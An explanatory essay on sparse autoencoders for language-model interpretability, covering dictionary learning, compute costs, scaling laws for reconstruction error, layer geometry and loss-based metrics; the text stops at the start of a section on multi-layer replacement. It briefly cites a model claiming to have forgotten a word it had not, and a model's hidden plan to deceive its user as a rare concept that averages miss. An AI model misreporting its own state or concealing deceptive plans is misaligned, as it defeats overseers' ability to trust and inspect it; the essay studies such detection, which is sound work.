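# Measuring whether more interpretability compute yields more understanding

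## Sparse autoencoders, compute and what counts as understanding

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. The underlying technique, dictionary learning, is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recounts how researchers in the 1990s used it to break natural images into reusable pieces, which they compared with the activity of cells in the visual cortex.

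Dictionary learning has no natural stopping point. A researcher can ask for a thousand parts or thirty million, train on more text or less, and study one layer of the model or all of them, and each increase takes more computing power. If a laboratory uses ten times more computing power on dictionary learning than it did before, it can easily measure that increase, but it will find it harder to tell what more it has learned about its model. Much of the difficulty is defining what "understanding a model" means.

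### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector, which later layers use and add to. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,304 entries.

The obvious way to interpret such activity, one neuron at a time, works poorly when a neuron responds to unrelated kinds of text. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is a single number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined the neurons of a very small language model, with one layer and 512 neurons in its main processing block. One neuron fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they can infer little about what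 the model is processing from the fact that it is active.

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, and their small overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts occur at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models and that mixed neurons do not prove it.

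Bricken and colleagues had already given a small example in which a neuron that responds to two contexts gives a lower loss than one that responds to a single context, even without superposition. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and there are four mutually exclusive, equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for the first context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

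If superposition is even roughly right, the goal is to find more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, with only a few active at any moment. Infinitely many combinations of strengths for these directions would normally produce the same vector, and sparsity makes it possible to prefer one of them.

### How the autoencoder encodes and decodes

Write x for an activation vector with d numbers, and n for the width of the autoencoder, which is its number of units, or latents. The encoder computes a strength for every latent:

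z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix with n rows and d columns, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z has n entries, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then builds a copy of the original activation:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of the matrix D is one latent's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. The copy is therefore a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength. For the token "Paris", one might hope the sum includes a large multiple of a "French city" direction, a smaller multiple of a "capital" direction, and a few others.

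Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths in z multiplied by a chosen constant λ, and it pushes most strengths to zero. The network could lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Researchers prevent this by fixing each direction at length one or by including the length in the penalty.

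A popular variant drops the penalty. In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK avoids the penalty's side effect of shrinking strengths that should be large. More importantly here, it fixes the sparsity (L0, the number of latents active on a token) at k, so a researcher can widen the dictionary without changing the sparsity.

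The training objective has no term for whether latents match concepts, so a person or another language model has to read the texts on which a latent fires and write a label for it. Sometimes the label fits well. In the experiment by Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron whose activity tracked that latent most closely responded to a mix of non-English languages.

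### What the compute buys

The matrices E and D each hold d × n weights, so the autoencoder has about 2 × d × n parameters. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to run the network forwards, a multiplication and an addition, and four to run the error backwards and find how each weight should change. The cost is then

operations ≈ 6 × (2 × d × n) × tokens

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, provides realistic settings. Its widest dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents, each dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With d = 2,304, the autoencoder has about 302 million parameters, so training takes 1.8 billion operations per token and about 9 × 10¹⁷ in total.

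This estimate can be too high because it assumes that every latent takes part in every calculation, when all but a few are zero. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the zeros, so only the encoder's forward pass touches every weight. That step accounts for one sixth of the total, so the software can reduce compute by up to a factor of six. The estimate can also be too low because it leaves out the compute needed to run the subject model (the language model under study) and produce the activations. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with two billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to process 500 million tokens, or half that if the run stops at the middle layer. Producing the data for one small dictionary can therefore take as much compute as training it, although several dictionaries can share the same data.

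Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of activations from a frontier model, GPT-4. Even if GPT-4's activation vectors were only as long as Gemma's, that run would take about 20,000 times as much compute as the worked example, according to the formula.

Ten times the compute can go into wider dictionaries, more tokens, or more layers. If the number of tokens is fixed, compute rises in proportion to width, so ten times the compute trains ten times as many latents. But wider dictionaries need more text before they stop improving. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so the compute needed to train a dictionary fully grows roughly as n^1.65. At that rate, ten times the compute gives a dictionary about four times as wide.

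Some of those latents may also do nothing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. About 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues later used better initialisation and an extra training term to reduce the share of dead latents to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

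More tokens also help because a latent can learn a rare concept only from text in which the concept occurs. In the subjective judgement of Bricken and colleagues, extra data made latents sharper and easier to interpret.

Each layer of a model has its own activations, so training a separate dictionary for each one multiplies the compute by the number of layers. Templeton and colleagues studied only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding all the concepts there. They judged that capturing everything in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model had taken.

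### Four things "understanding" can mean

Researchers have not agreed on what "understanding" means. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they do not yet share a formal definition even of a "mechanistic description". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They divide the work into decomposing the network, describing the components, and validating the descriptions. Training a sparse autoencoder accomplishes only the decomposition, so a larger dictionary alone does not establish greater understanding.

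The word covers at least four different achievements, and a method can deliver one without the others.

The most modest is describing the model's state, that is, listing the concepts active as it processes a token. An accurate list can still leave open how the model is using those concepts. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, the active latents included one for ghosts and souls and one for artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. The researchers warned against reading malicious goals into this result, since a model may well use its concept of dangerous AI while explaining that its makers trained it to be harmless. They also noted that a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying to anyone.

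Predicting behaviour is a stricter test, because a prediction can fail. Barez and colleagues propose a direct measure called explanation utility. People read an explanation of some mechanism and predict what the model will do on inputs they have not seen, and their score is their success rate minus that of people who had no explanation. An explanation that doesn't improve predictions scores zero, however appealing it is.

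A third achievement is changing one behaviour without side effects. The RAVEL test, which Karvonen and colleagues include in their suite, measures whether editing a few latents can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language. Barez and colleagues define an edit's specificity as its effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. An edit that moves the target by 0.6 and two controls by 0.1 each has a specificity of 0.75.

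Researchers can locate a mechanism correctly and still be unable to change it, partly because other components may compensate when they disable one. They can also control a behavior without fully describing its mechanism. For example, a direction that reliably switches a model's refusals on and off may be only one of several structures through which the model represents refusal.

Finally, sparse autoencoders can reveal something nobody was looking for. Templeton and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which its architecture does not allow, and the model wrote that it had. Among the latents active just before the answer, they found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they forced that latent to twice its normal maximum, the model produced the word and wrote that it could not really forget. They had not expected such a latent to matter, and a researcher training a classifier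 for a concept chosen in advance would have had no reason to choose internal conflict.

Their other illustration is a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that it tracked black and white pieces, but it tracked the current player's pieces and the opponent's. Templeton and colleagues argue that dictionary learning would not have started from this wrong assumption, but it still might not have found the right answer. Robert Aizi's 2024 report, which they cite, found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 board-state concepts in an Othello model.

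Prediction is indispensable to a safety decision, because someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it will do in situations nobody has tested. The predictions therefore have to hold on inputs unlike those the analysis used. Templeton and colleagues hope interpretability can serve as a "test set for safety", a way of telling whether a model that looked safe in training will be safe in use. Discovery is nearly as important, because evaluators can write ordinary tests only for dangers they have already thought of. Control becomes necessary when the proposed remedy is an edit to the model's internals. A description of the model's state may contribute to any of these, but it is not by itself grounds for releasing a model or holding it back.

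### What a proxy must do

Researchers cannot measure any of these achievements directly from a training run, so they rely on proxies for understanding that are easier to compute. This is mainly because nobody knows the true list of concepts that a language model uses. That gap led Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, to set out criteria for auditing the benchmark scores.

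Researchers have looked for a good proxy for as long as the method has existed. Bricken and colleagues first tried a measure from information theory, reasoning that the best dictionary should minimise the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together. This measure did not generally agree with their own sense of which latents were interpretable. They reported finding no satisfactory single metric, and instead used manual inspection, counts of how often latents fired, reconstruction error, and toy models with known true concepts.

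A usable proxy for understanding has to rise when understanding rises, and researchers have seen proxies fail this test. Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function. It improved their proxy metrics but made the resulting latents less interpretable, for reasons they could not identify.

An autoencoder's score also has to beat a random baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built dictionaries with either the directions or the pattern of firing constrained to random values, and compared them with fully trained ones. The randomised versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained dictionaries, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing (a test of whether a few latents isolate a known concept), and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. These results are compatible with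 trained dictionaries having learned something real, but they make an interpretability score of 0.90 weak evidence of it, because dictionaries without full training score almost as high. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) addresses the same concern in models that process images, comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations to see which metrics can distinguish them.

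A proxy should also convert into something a person can do, and this requirement gets the least attention. The training loss that Templeton and colleagues minimised adds squared error to a sparsity penalty with a weight of 5, a value they had little confidence was optimal, and no one can say what a drop of 0.01 in that sum would let a person do. The measure that Barez and colleagues call debugging utility does convert. It is the probability that a person fixes a model's error with the explanation minus the probability without it, so a value of 0.2 means twenty more repairs in every hundred attempts. A laboratory can compare that gain with what the same money would have bought in ordinary testing. Without some conversion of this kind, it cannot tell whether its tenfold increase in compute was worth making.

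### The unlimited dictionary

A thought experiment shows how poorly a proxy can track what it is meant to measure. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both describe an infinitely wide autoencoder that uses a single latent for each input. Every possible activation vector has its own latent, whose direction matches that vector exactly. The encoder activates that latent, and the decoder scales its direction to reproduce the vector perfectly. Reconstruction error is then zero and L0 is one, the best values either can take for a non-zero activation.

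The result is a lookup table. Two sentences about Paris that produce slightly different activations get unrelated latents, so nothing in the dictionary corresponds to Paris. Each latent only labels a single state. A new input activates a latent that has never been active before, which gives no basis for predicting what the model will do, and editing one latent changes the model's response to only one activation. Researchers can't discover anything from the table either, because it restates the data it came from.

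Real dictionaries are far from this limit, and in the range where researchers work, lower loss often does go with better latents. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with low loss tended to be interpretable, provided the sparsity penalty was reasonable. But every increase in width brings a dictionary closer to the lookup table, and some of the resulting drop in loss doesn't reflect better latents. With 32 latents active per token, identifying them takes about 394 bits in a dictionary of 65,536 latents and about 650 bits in one of 16 million. The wider autoencoder's encoder passes more information to its decoder, so it can reconstruct activations better even if its latents are no more meaningful. Gao and colleagues concede for this reason that comparing reconstruction error across widths is not fair.

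## Reconstruction error as compute grows

Despite that problem, researchers know more about how reconstruction error responds to compute than about how any other measure does. They can calculate it directly from the activations, without concept labels or human judges. A team at Anthropic fitted scaling laws to a loss that combined reconstruction error with sparsity. Gao and colleagues then held sparsity fixed and fitted the error alone, using activations from GPT-4. Later work usually starts from their equations.

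### How OpenAI measured the error

The OpenAI team took activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They reasoned that a layer near the end should contain many concepts without being specialised for predicting the next token. They subtracted the mean of each vector's entries from that vector, then scaled every vector to the same length. They report error as the squared difference between an activation and its copy, divided by the squared difference from always guessing the average activation. A score of 1 is no better than guessing the average, 0 is a perfect copy, and 0.2 means that the copy misses a fifth of the variance.

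Gao and colleagues used text excerpts only 64 tokens long. They found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, so the same dictionaries would probably score worse on long documents.

The paper reports two series of training runs. The first finds the lowest error for a given compute budget, regardless of whether training had finished. The second finds the lowest error for a given dictionary width by training until the error had almost stopped falling. Training the dictionary of 16 million latents that far would have taken too much compute, so the largest run is missing from the second series.

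### The compute law

For the best error at a given budget, Gao and colleagues fitted

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The constant 0.09 is the irreducible floor, the error that remains in the fit however large C becomes. The other term is the reducible part.

Because the exponent is small, the reducible part of the error falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.084), or 0.82, an 18% cut. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.084) times the compute, or about 3,800 times as much.

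| Share of GPT-4's pretraining compute | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| One ten-millionth | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The team's plot covers roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the smallest autoencoders in it are off the trend. The last two rows of the table are extrapolations. If the law held that far, increasing the compute for one layer's dictionary from 0.1% of pretraining compute to 100%, as much as was used to train the whole model, would lower the error only from about 0.19 to about 0.15.

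*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also found slow power laws in a very different setting, text embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a whole passage. The data were embeddings of more than 420,000 abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers. The error fell roughly as C^(−0.11) with 16 active latents and C^(−0.16) with 64, so halving it takes roughly 76 to 550 times the compute. The exponent on width ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. These fits have no floor, but one may not be visible over the short range tested, since the widest dictionary had only nine times as many latents as the embedding had entries.

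### Width and sparsity together

For autoencoders trained until they stopped improving, Gao and colleagues fitted a joint law in the width n and the number of active latents k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β₁ ln k + β₂ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The constants are α = −0.50, β₁ = 0.26, β₂ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The law applies only when k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the length of the activation vector. At k = 32 it simplifies to

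L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Doubling the width multiplies the first term, the reducible part of the error, by 2^(−0.163), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the reducible part is 0.25 and the total is 0.445, so doubling the width lowers the total to 0.42. Halving the reducible part takes about 71 times as many latents. If the compute for a fully trained dictionary grows as n^1.65, that takes about 1,100 times the compute, the same order of magnitude as the factor of 3,800 from the compute law.

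Sparsity has a large effect on these numbers. Raising k from 32 to 64 in the same dictionary lowers the error to 0.40, which would take a dictionary more than three times as wide at k = 32. But a person then has twice as many active latents to read on every token, so an error figure means little without the sparsity. Doubling the width also removes a larger share of the reducible error when more latents are active (14% at k = 128).

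The two laws give different values for the floor, the error that would remain with an unlimited dictionary. The joint law gives 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.16 even for k = 512, the least sparse setting in the fit, while the compute law gives 0.09. The floor is better understood as an extrapolation from a curve fitted over a limited range of sizes than as a measurement.

A more recent scaling law gives a similar floor at the same sparsity. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries on a middle layer of Meta's open model Llama-3.1 8B, with 32 latents active on average. Dictionaries of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 latents captured 65.3%, 68.1%, 70.3% and 72.0% of the variance, so the gain from each doubling shrank from 2.8 points to 2.2 and then 1.7. The fitted ceiling is 76%, or a floor of 0.24, but it is extrapolated from four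 widths.

Koriagin and colleagues also varied the number of distinct activations separately from the amount of training. With a budget of 1.28 billion training tokens, the narrowest dictionary did almost as well when trained on the same 20 million activations 64 times as when every activation was new. The widest needed 160 million distinct activations, so the number required grew in proportion to width. Reusing activations can save much of the compute otherwise spent running the subject model, but it does not raise the limit on reconstruction quality.

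### Larger subject models

The return also depends on the size of the model being studied. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with k = 32 on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and ranged down to about a millionth of its pretraining compute. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse for them, so each doubling of width removed a smaller share of the error. Koriagin and colleagues found a difference in the same direction between two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A dictionary of 32,000 latents captured 79.6% of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

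Error will therefore rise if a laboratory keeps its dictionaries the same size while its models grow. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, the announcement of the GPT-4 study, suggested that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of latents. At k = 32, the joint law extrapolates to an error of 0.25, or 25% of the variance, for a billion latents and 0.22 for a trillion, though both widths are far outside the range of the fit.

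### The Geometric Wall

The GPT-4 and Llama laws each describe a single layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one law fits a whole model. It used 844 sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, an open collection from Google DeepMind that covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B.

Reconstruction error rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and then climbed sharply in the final layers. Using more active latents lowered the error at every layer but did not change this pattern.

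The effect of width on error also varied by layer. The exponent started high near the input, fell to a low in the middle layers, and rose to a second peak about five-sixths of the way through the model. At that peak it was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's exponent, which is 0.181 at k = 50 and which OpenAI measured on activations from the same depth. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma, its published law describes a layer where extra width reduces error more than it does in the surrounding layers. At the three layers of the 2B model that Zaher and colleagues examined most closely, the exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, so doubling the width cut the error by 8% at one layer and 15% at another.

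Their explanation is that the activation vectors at a given layer lie near a curved surface within the 2,304 or 3,584 dimensions available to them. At the layers in question, a point on this surface can move in only about 15 to 26 independent directions, a number called the surface's intrinsic dimension. A dictionary reconstructs each activation by adding a few fixed directions, which amounts to covering the curved surface with flat pieces. The gap between a flat piece and the surface grows in proportion to the curvature and to the square of the distance from the point where they touch. A surface with more dimensions takes more pieces to cover, and a more curved one leaves larger gaps under each piece.

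Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the exponent across layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger one. But curvature and the exponent both change smoothly with depth, and two smooth curves often correlate, so the researchers withheld blocks of neighbouring layers and tried to predict their exponents. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83% of the variance in the withheld layers' exponents in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. The best formula based on depth alone explained 18% in the larger model and did worse than guessing the average in the smaller.

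To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature, the researchers built 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, setting the two properties independently, and trained dictionaries of five widths on each surface. The dictionaries reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. On curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error remaining at the greatest width, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%.

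So curvature mainly affects the floor, and the Gemma results are consistent with this. The collection has enough widths to estimate a floor at six layers, and within each model the more curved layers had higher floors. The 2B model's three layers have nearly the same exponent, between 0.38 and 0.40, once the fit includes a floor. In these fits, the floor makes up about a third of a 16,000-latent dictionary's error at the least curved of the three layers and nearly two-thirds at the most curved.

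There are only six floors, and uneven training may have distorted them. Google DeepMind trained the dictionaries with 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and those with a million latents on 16 billion. Zaher and colleagues calculate that the widest would have needed about 60 billion tokens to be equally well trained. Undertraining raises the error of the widest dictionaries, which flattens the curve and can look like a floor. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the dictionary with 128,000 latents even had a higher error than the one with 16,000. The artificial surfaces avoid this problem because dictionaries of every width were trained with the same stopping rule, but these surfaces are much simpler than a language model's activations.

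The word "wall" is also too strong. Zaher and colleagues argue that when k is small, curvature leaves some error even in an infinitely wide dictionary. The lookup table from the previous section is a counterexample, because with one latent for every point on the surface, the error is zero however curved the surface is. But the error approaches zero very slowly as the dictionary widens. On a 15-dimensional surface, halving the spacing between latents takes 2^15 (about 33,000) times as many latents. In their conclusion, they make the weaker claim that added width reduces the remaining error only slowly over the range that anyone can train.

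### What the dictionary leaves out

Gao and colleagues had not expected the error to have a floor, since a large enough autoencoder can copy anything, but a curve with a floor fitted their data much better. They suggested that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, possibly including pure noise. To see how noise would behave, they trained autoencoders on random vectors about as long as the activations of GPT-2 small. Doubling the width cut the error by about 3% on the random vectors and by about 16% on the real activations. Some noise in GPT-4's activations would therefore be enough to bend the error curve.

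In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) computed the error vector x − x̂ for each activation x and its copy x̂, then found the linear formula that best predicts this error from x. They called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The division is useful because a concept missing from the dictionary is still a direction in x, which a linear formula can often pick out, while mistakes in the encoder's choice of latents and strengths depend on x in a more complicated way.

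Across Gemma 2 dictionaries of different widths and sparsities, the formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. In the middle layers of both Gemma 2 models, wider dictionaries had less linear error, but nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. In the other layers tested, nonlinear error fell somewhat as width increased. Wide and narrow dictionaries reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

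Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources: concepts the dictionary has not yet learned, a dense component of the activation that no short sum of directions can express, and small errors the autoencoder makes in the directions and strengths of its latents. On this account, linear error comes mostly from the first two sources and nonlinear error mostly from the third.

Researchers tested the method for estimating the dense component and the introduced error on artificial activations with known answers, built from a dictionary's reconstructions. The estimate of the dense component rose as they added noise to the activations (correlation 0.98), and the estimate of introduced error rose as they added noise to the reconstructions (0.90). The method failed on sums of random vectors, so it depends on the artificial data resembling real activations.

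Other experiments suggest that more training of the same kind would not remove the nonlinear part of the error. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each kind of error separately. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are small, but both support that conclusion. They also replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents and strengths, which reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

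The remainder is unlikely to be pure noise. When Engels and colleagues added either kind of error back to the copy, the subject model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the amount restored, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains something the model uses. Curvature is a plausible source, because the gap between a curved surface and its flat approximation is a nonlinear function of position, but neither study traced the nonlinear error directly to curvature. Some noise may also be present. The evidence favours a mixture of concepts that a wider dictionary would add and structure that a short sum of fixed directions expresses badly. More compute helps with the missing concepts, but capturing that structure may require a different kind of dictionary.

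### From error to knowledge

Within the range of existing runs, a laboratory can use these laws to forecast reconstruction error fairly well for a given layer, sparsity and compute budget. But it has no rule for converting that forecast into a number of concepts learned or behaviours predicted.

Squared error weights a concept by how often and how strongly it is active. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variance on that token. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises the average error by one ten-millionth, too little to notice in a total of 0.2. If the concept is a model's plan to deceive its user, it matters far more than a common punctuation pattern that contributes a thousand times as much to the error. A wider dictionary may also lower the error by using more latents to cover the same curved surface, without capturing any new concept.

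Error can also fall while other measures stay flat or get worse. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 latents on increasingly varied activations. Reconstruction improved and then levelled off, but feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead, became more common. Sparse probing accuracy barely changed. In the embeddings study, O'Neill and colleagues found that wider dictionaries with more active latents had lower error, but their labels predicted less accurately when latents would fire. They think this is because such dictionaries learn narrower concepts, which are harder to label, so the lower accuracy need not mean that the dictionaries are less informative. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends separately reporting reconstruction, sparsity,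 the ability to distinguish meanings and the effect on the model's predictions.

Even if we could predict the reconstruction error perfectly, we would still have to check what the latents mean. When OpenAI announced the GPT-4 dictionary, it acknowledged that many of the latents were still hard to interpret and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

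## The prediction loss a dictionary adds

A more direct test of a dictionary measures how much worse the subject model predicts the next token when it uses the dictionary's copies. Researchers run the model on ordinary text and replace the activation at one layer with the autoencoder's copy of it, so the later layers work from the copy.

The usual score for prediction is cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. It is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.4 nats means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−2.4), or about 9%. The added loss is the loss with the copy in place minus the original loss.

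*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) contains an early measurement of this loss. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, with the dictionary's reconstructions increased the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the added loss was ln(40/25), or 0.47 nats.

Squared error counts a mistake equally in every direction, whether or not the later layers use that direction. Added loss weights each mistake by its effect on the model's predictions. For small mistakes,

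added loss ≈ g · (x̂ − x)

where g is the gradient, which records how quickly the loss rises as each entry of the activation changes. Suppose one copy misses along a direction that the later layers ignore, and another misses by the same distance along a direction they use to choose between "he" and "she". The squared errors are equal, but only the second mistake changes what the model predicts. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1 8B, reports explained variance for the accuracy of the copy and added loss for its effect on the model.

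### Loss recovered

An added loss of 0.2 nats is hard to judge by itself. Bricken and colleagues therefore compared the damage from the copy with the damage from deleting the activation, which means setting every entry to zero. The formula in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is equivalent to

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_copy) / (L_deleted − L_original)

where each L is the model's loss under that condition. An autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that copies perfectly scores 100%.

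Suppose the loss is 2.4 nats originally, 2.6 with the copy and 12 with the activation deleted. Loss recovered is then 9.4/9.6, or 98%, even though the copy adds 0.2 nats, which is a substantial increase for a language model. In early scaling-law experiments, loss fell roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.076. At that rate, a model with a loss of 2.6 has about a third as many parameters as one with a loss of 2.4.

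The percentage is high because deletion raises the loss so much. Researchers train most dictionaries on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Deleting it removes everything the earlier layers have computed about the text. A model guessing uniformly among 160,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12 nats, so almost any copy scores well by comparison. In the same example, a copy could score 90% and still add 0.96 nats to the loss, which would cut the typical probability of the correct token from 9% to 3.5%.

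Scores from different parts of a model are not comparable either. If deleting the output of a small component raises the loss by only 0.1 nats and the copy adds 0.02, loss recovered is 80%, even though this copy adds only a tenth as much loss as the one that scored 98%. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) instead used added loss as its main measure of fidelity. The comparison with deletion is still in use, for example in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

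### Equivalent pretraining compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale, based on how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the copy in place. For their dictionary of 16 million latents, this was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A footnote gives the same dictionary's score against deletion as 98.2%.

These two figures measure the same damage. Loss falls slowly as pretraining compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute. The 10% means that the average quality of GPT-4's predictions falls to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. It does not mean that the dictionary contains a tenth of GPT-4's concepts, or that GPT-4 loses nine-tenths of its abilities.

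Converting the added loss to equivalent compute requires a curve of loss against compute for the subject model's family, which few outside researchers have for a commercial model. Gao and colleagues give the equivalent compute for only one dictionary, so their result doesn't show how it rises as a laboratory uses more compute for dictionary learning.

### What the average hides

Both scales start from an average over ordinary text, so, like squared error, they can barely change when the copy omits a rare concept. If the copy raises the prediction loss by 10 nats on one token in a million, the average rises by only 0.00001 nats.

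Kissane and co-workers found that dictionaries trained on chat data captured a latent for refusing requests, while dictionaries trained on the Pile, a general collection of text, did not (cited in Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*). General text contains few requests that a model would refuse, so the missing latent would add almost nothing to the loss there. Specialised training also helped in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), where dictionaries each trained for a particular domain explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones and recovered more of the loss.

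Chen and colleagues also tested how a single dictionary affects a model's abilities. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Subject model | MMLU, original | MMLU, with copy | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 55.0 | 50.9 |
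| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

The largest model lost the least on MMLU and the most on HellaSwag, a difference that a single loss figure cannot show. The effect also varies by token. When Chen and colleagues lightly retrained a model to work with the copy, its average loss fell, but its loss rose on 37% of tokens.

Cross-entropy loss also depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the original model gives "Paris" 40% and "Lyon" 30%, and the altered model gives "Paris" 40% and "Berlin" 30%, the loss is the same whenever the next token is "Paris". Gao and colleagues therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible tokens and would detect this change.

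### Replacing several layers at once

The standard test replaces one layer at a time. But tracing how concepts at one layer produce concepts at the next requires dictionaries at several layers, and each later dictionary receives activations that the earlier copies have distorted.

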